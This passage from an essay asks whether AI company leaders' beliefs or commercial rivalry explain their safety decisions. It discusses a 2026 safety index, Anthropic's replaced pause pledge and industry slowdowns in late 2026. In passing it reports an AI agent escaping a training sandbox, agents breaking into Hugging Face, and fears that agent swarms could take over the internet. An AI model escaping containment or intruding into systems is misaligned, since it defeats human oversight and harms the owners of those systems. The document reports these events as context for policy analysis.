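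| Company | Leader's stated view of catastrophe from AI | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei: 25% chance that things go very badly | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | Altman: signed the 2023 statement on extinction | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis: signed the same statement | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | Zuckerberg: long dismissive, more guarded since 2025 | D+ (1.32) | C− | F |
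| xAI | Musk: 10 to 20% chance that AI ends humanity | F (0.65) | D | F |

The three companies whose chief executives signed the extinction statement took the top three places, which fits the view that belief matters. The French company Mistral, whose leaders the reviewers accused of downplaying and sometimes dismissing the dangers of frontier AI, came last of the nine. But xAI is a serious exception, because it scored half as much as Meta even though Musk has warned about AI for longer than the other companies' leaders. Musk kept warning about AI between the December 2025 edition and this one, but xAI fell from fourth place to seventh while Meta rose from sixth to fourth.

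Commercial incentives could also produce this ranking, since Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, which may pay more for a supplier they trust. Wealth is a poor explanation, since Meta is one of the richest companies in the world. Anthropic and OpenAI received the same poor grade in existential safety, where fear of a catastrophe should make the most difference.

The index is open to several good objections. The reviewers mostly graded what companies publish and promise, and as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out, the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. Answering the institute's survey is one of the indicators, and xAI was the only one of the five companies that did not return it, so some of its low score may reflect that. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that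 called for a ban on developing superintelligence, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the index's publisher.

The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades secret, so outsiders can't tell how closely the reviewers agreed. OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is only 0.27 points, and a single reviewer could have produced it by marking DeepMind two full grades lower. Disagreement among reviewers is much less likely to explain the two-point gap between Anthropic and xAI.

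In a summary of the index, the Future of Life Institute (2026) says it publishes the grades because competition "may reward profits over safety", and it hopes bad publicity will counter that incentive. It doesn't attribute the problem to ideology.

The reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges supports that diagnosis. The companies had pledged to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a dangerous limit, and some cited competitors as a reason for the change. Their leaders ranged from Amodei, who feared catastrophe, to Zuckerberg, who had called such talk irresponsible. Since companies with such different beliefs weakened the same kind of pledge, a shared pressure is the more likely cause. Belief is somewhat more useful for predicting which companies are more careful than others.

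### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. It replaced that promise on 24 February 2026. Time reported that under the new policy Anthropic would match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and would delay development only if its leaders thought it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

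The change reversed the burden of proof. Anthropic had previously needed adequate safeguards before it could continue, whereas under the new policy someone had to establish two things before it would slow down. The engineers at Morton Thiokol faced a similar reversal the night before *Challenger* flew, but Anthropic made the change openly, and its leaders did not think their AI was safe by default.

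Jared Kaplan, who had been responsible for the policy, told Time that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training models while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to study the most advanced models. It also said governments had been slow to act and tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. It offered regular public reports on risk in place of the old promise, and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

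This argument about how little one company can achieve is reasonable, but it was nearly as good in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and got credit for it. A promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing puts it at a disadvantage.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends the company more broadly, calling its strategy a "race to the top" in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and others copy them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in that practice. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission. It clearly did so at least once, when it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models and lost the contract, in the same week that it dropped its pledge. A company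 that cared only about money would probably have given in.

Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence and by doing so draws other companies into the race. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, of weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for self-serving regulation. They concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The next day Anthropic sold shares to the public, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86*.

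More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism, and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, which wants to halt work on superintelligence. They hold opposed views of technology, but they can agree that a company misdescribes itself without agreeing on what it should do instead. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, also signed, four months after his institute's reviewers had ranked Anthropic first. His signature is consistent with that ranking, because the best grade was only a C+.

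The signatories are right that Anthropic weakened its pledges. Amodei denies that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but he accepts that the strategy works better for a company in the lead. The signatories' complaint about lobbying is the same one David Sacks makes, and it doesn't show that the laws would be bad.

Anthropic is the hardest case to explain by techno-optimism, because its founders feared AI and the company still loosened its rules. Kaplan gave rivalry as the reason. Money could also explain the change, because less than two weeks earlier Anthropic had raised $30 billion from investors who presumably did not expect it to stop training models. We can't tell from the dates whether rivalry or money mattered more.

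### The turn of late 2026

In September 2026 Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk responded favourably. Later that month OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it.

Both companies went further on 30 November. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment and related projects. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier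 company wait 60 to 90 days.

Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

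Neither man had become a pessimist about technology. Amodei opens his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), with the hope that AI will cure most major diseases, and mentions that his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Discussing his proposal on Andreessen Horowitz's podcast in December, Altman said that he was a natural accelerationist and had come, with regret, to favour a cap, according to 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of the interview. He wasn't confident that humanity would avoid serious trouble if AI now began to improve itself entirely on its own. His hosts had little sympathy for caps, which makes his statement somewhat more credible, though he may have stressed his regret to please them.

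Amodei's determinism did shift, since he had called a substantial slowdown untenable as recently as January. He cited two pieces of evidence for the change: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He feared that a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

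He also said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to be worth studying. Learning about alignment from them, he said, would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. This argument has some merit, but if researchers can use a pause well only once models are capable of deception and cyberattacks, companies will always have a reason to keep going until their models are dangerous.

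Incentives had changed too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic asked for a slower race while it was winning, preparing to sell shares and reporting two profitable quarters in a row. If everyone slows equally, the leader stays ahead. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% on the morning it announced its own delay, although one morning's trading is weak evidence of what investors will tolerate.

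How far the delay set Anthropic back is also disputed. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a calculation by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working while the training run is on hold, so they can start it with better methods.

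Both could be right. Customers might get the next model six weeks late even if the company makes up nearly all the lost time before it develops much more dangerous systems. That makes the delay a much smaller sacrifice than "six weeks" suggests, though it could still be useful if it makes the model harder to steal, which was part of its purpose.

The waiting period would do more, because it applies again to every new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait by 37 days. Researchers would lose little while waiting, since they could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. At roughly two days of delay for each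 day waited, postponing superintelligence by one year would require a wait of about six months per model. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the 14-day offer to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

These estimates depend on a speculative model, and Lifland's group wants a pause, so it has a reason to find smaller measures inadequate. Still, the companies' behavior in late 2026 fits rivalry well. They took modest steps alone but made the large ones depend on other companies or on a law. The Future of Life Institute had noticed the same pattern before the July incident. Several companies had endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced competitors, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time.

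New evidence seems to have mattered as well. Karpf's argument about protecting a lead applies to Anthropic but not to OpenAI, which he says was losing. Yet OpenAI paused on its own in September, right after an incident, and says it did so "at a real competitive cost". If nothing but incentives had changed, it would have had little reason to pause before anyone else agreed to.

### Belief as a justification

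These cases suggest a more limited role for belief, in which competition or money usually prompts a decision, and belief serves to justify it and determines who has to prove their case. Anthropic's policy change is the clearest example. The company acted under competitive pressure and justified the change with a determinist argument, and the new rule shifted the burden of proof to those who wanted to slow down.

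In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman write that AI should empower people and leave them in control, and that this belief is "both the reason to keep building AI" and the reason to limit it. Because the belief supports both courses, it can't by itself explain why OpenAI chose one of them at a particular time.

Belief may also follow from strategy. Amodei holds that careful work can make the risks acceptably small, and Mowshowitz writes that he "has to take this position" because nothing else would justify what Anthropic does. But Amodei was publishing research on AI's dangers by 2016, well before he had a company to defend. He and his colleagues later left OpenAI partly over safety, so belief did prompt the founding of Anthropic.

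The interaction view can easily be made to fit any outcome, but evidence that companies under the same pressure always ended up with equally weak rules would count against it, because their beliefs would then be making no difference. That hasn't quite happened. After all four companies had weakened their pledges, the reviewers still graded their safety frameworks from B− at Anthropic to C− at Meta. This fits the idea that belief affects how far a company gives way to pressure, though Anthropic's business customers might also explain the difference.

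A stronger objection is that managers in a hurry can act without a justification, as OpenAI's managers seem to have done when they rushed the tests of GPT-4o.

The burden of proof still matters when the evidence is unclear. Google released Bard although some of its reviewers doubted it was ready. OpenAI had doubts about GPT-6.1 Astra and cancelled it without waiting for proof that it would do harm. The cases differ in many other ways, including how dangerous the models were. A better test would compare launch reviews at one company before and after a rival's release, and record who had to prove what. Google's slides about its "green lane", which managers wrote within weeks of ChatGPT's release, are the closest substitute for such a test.
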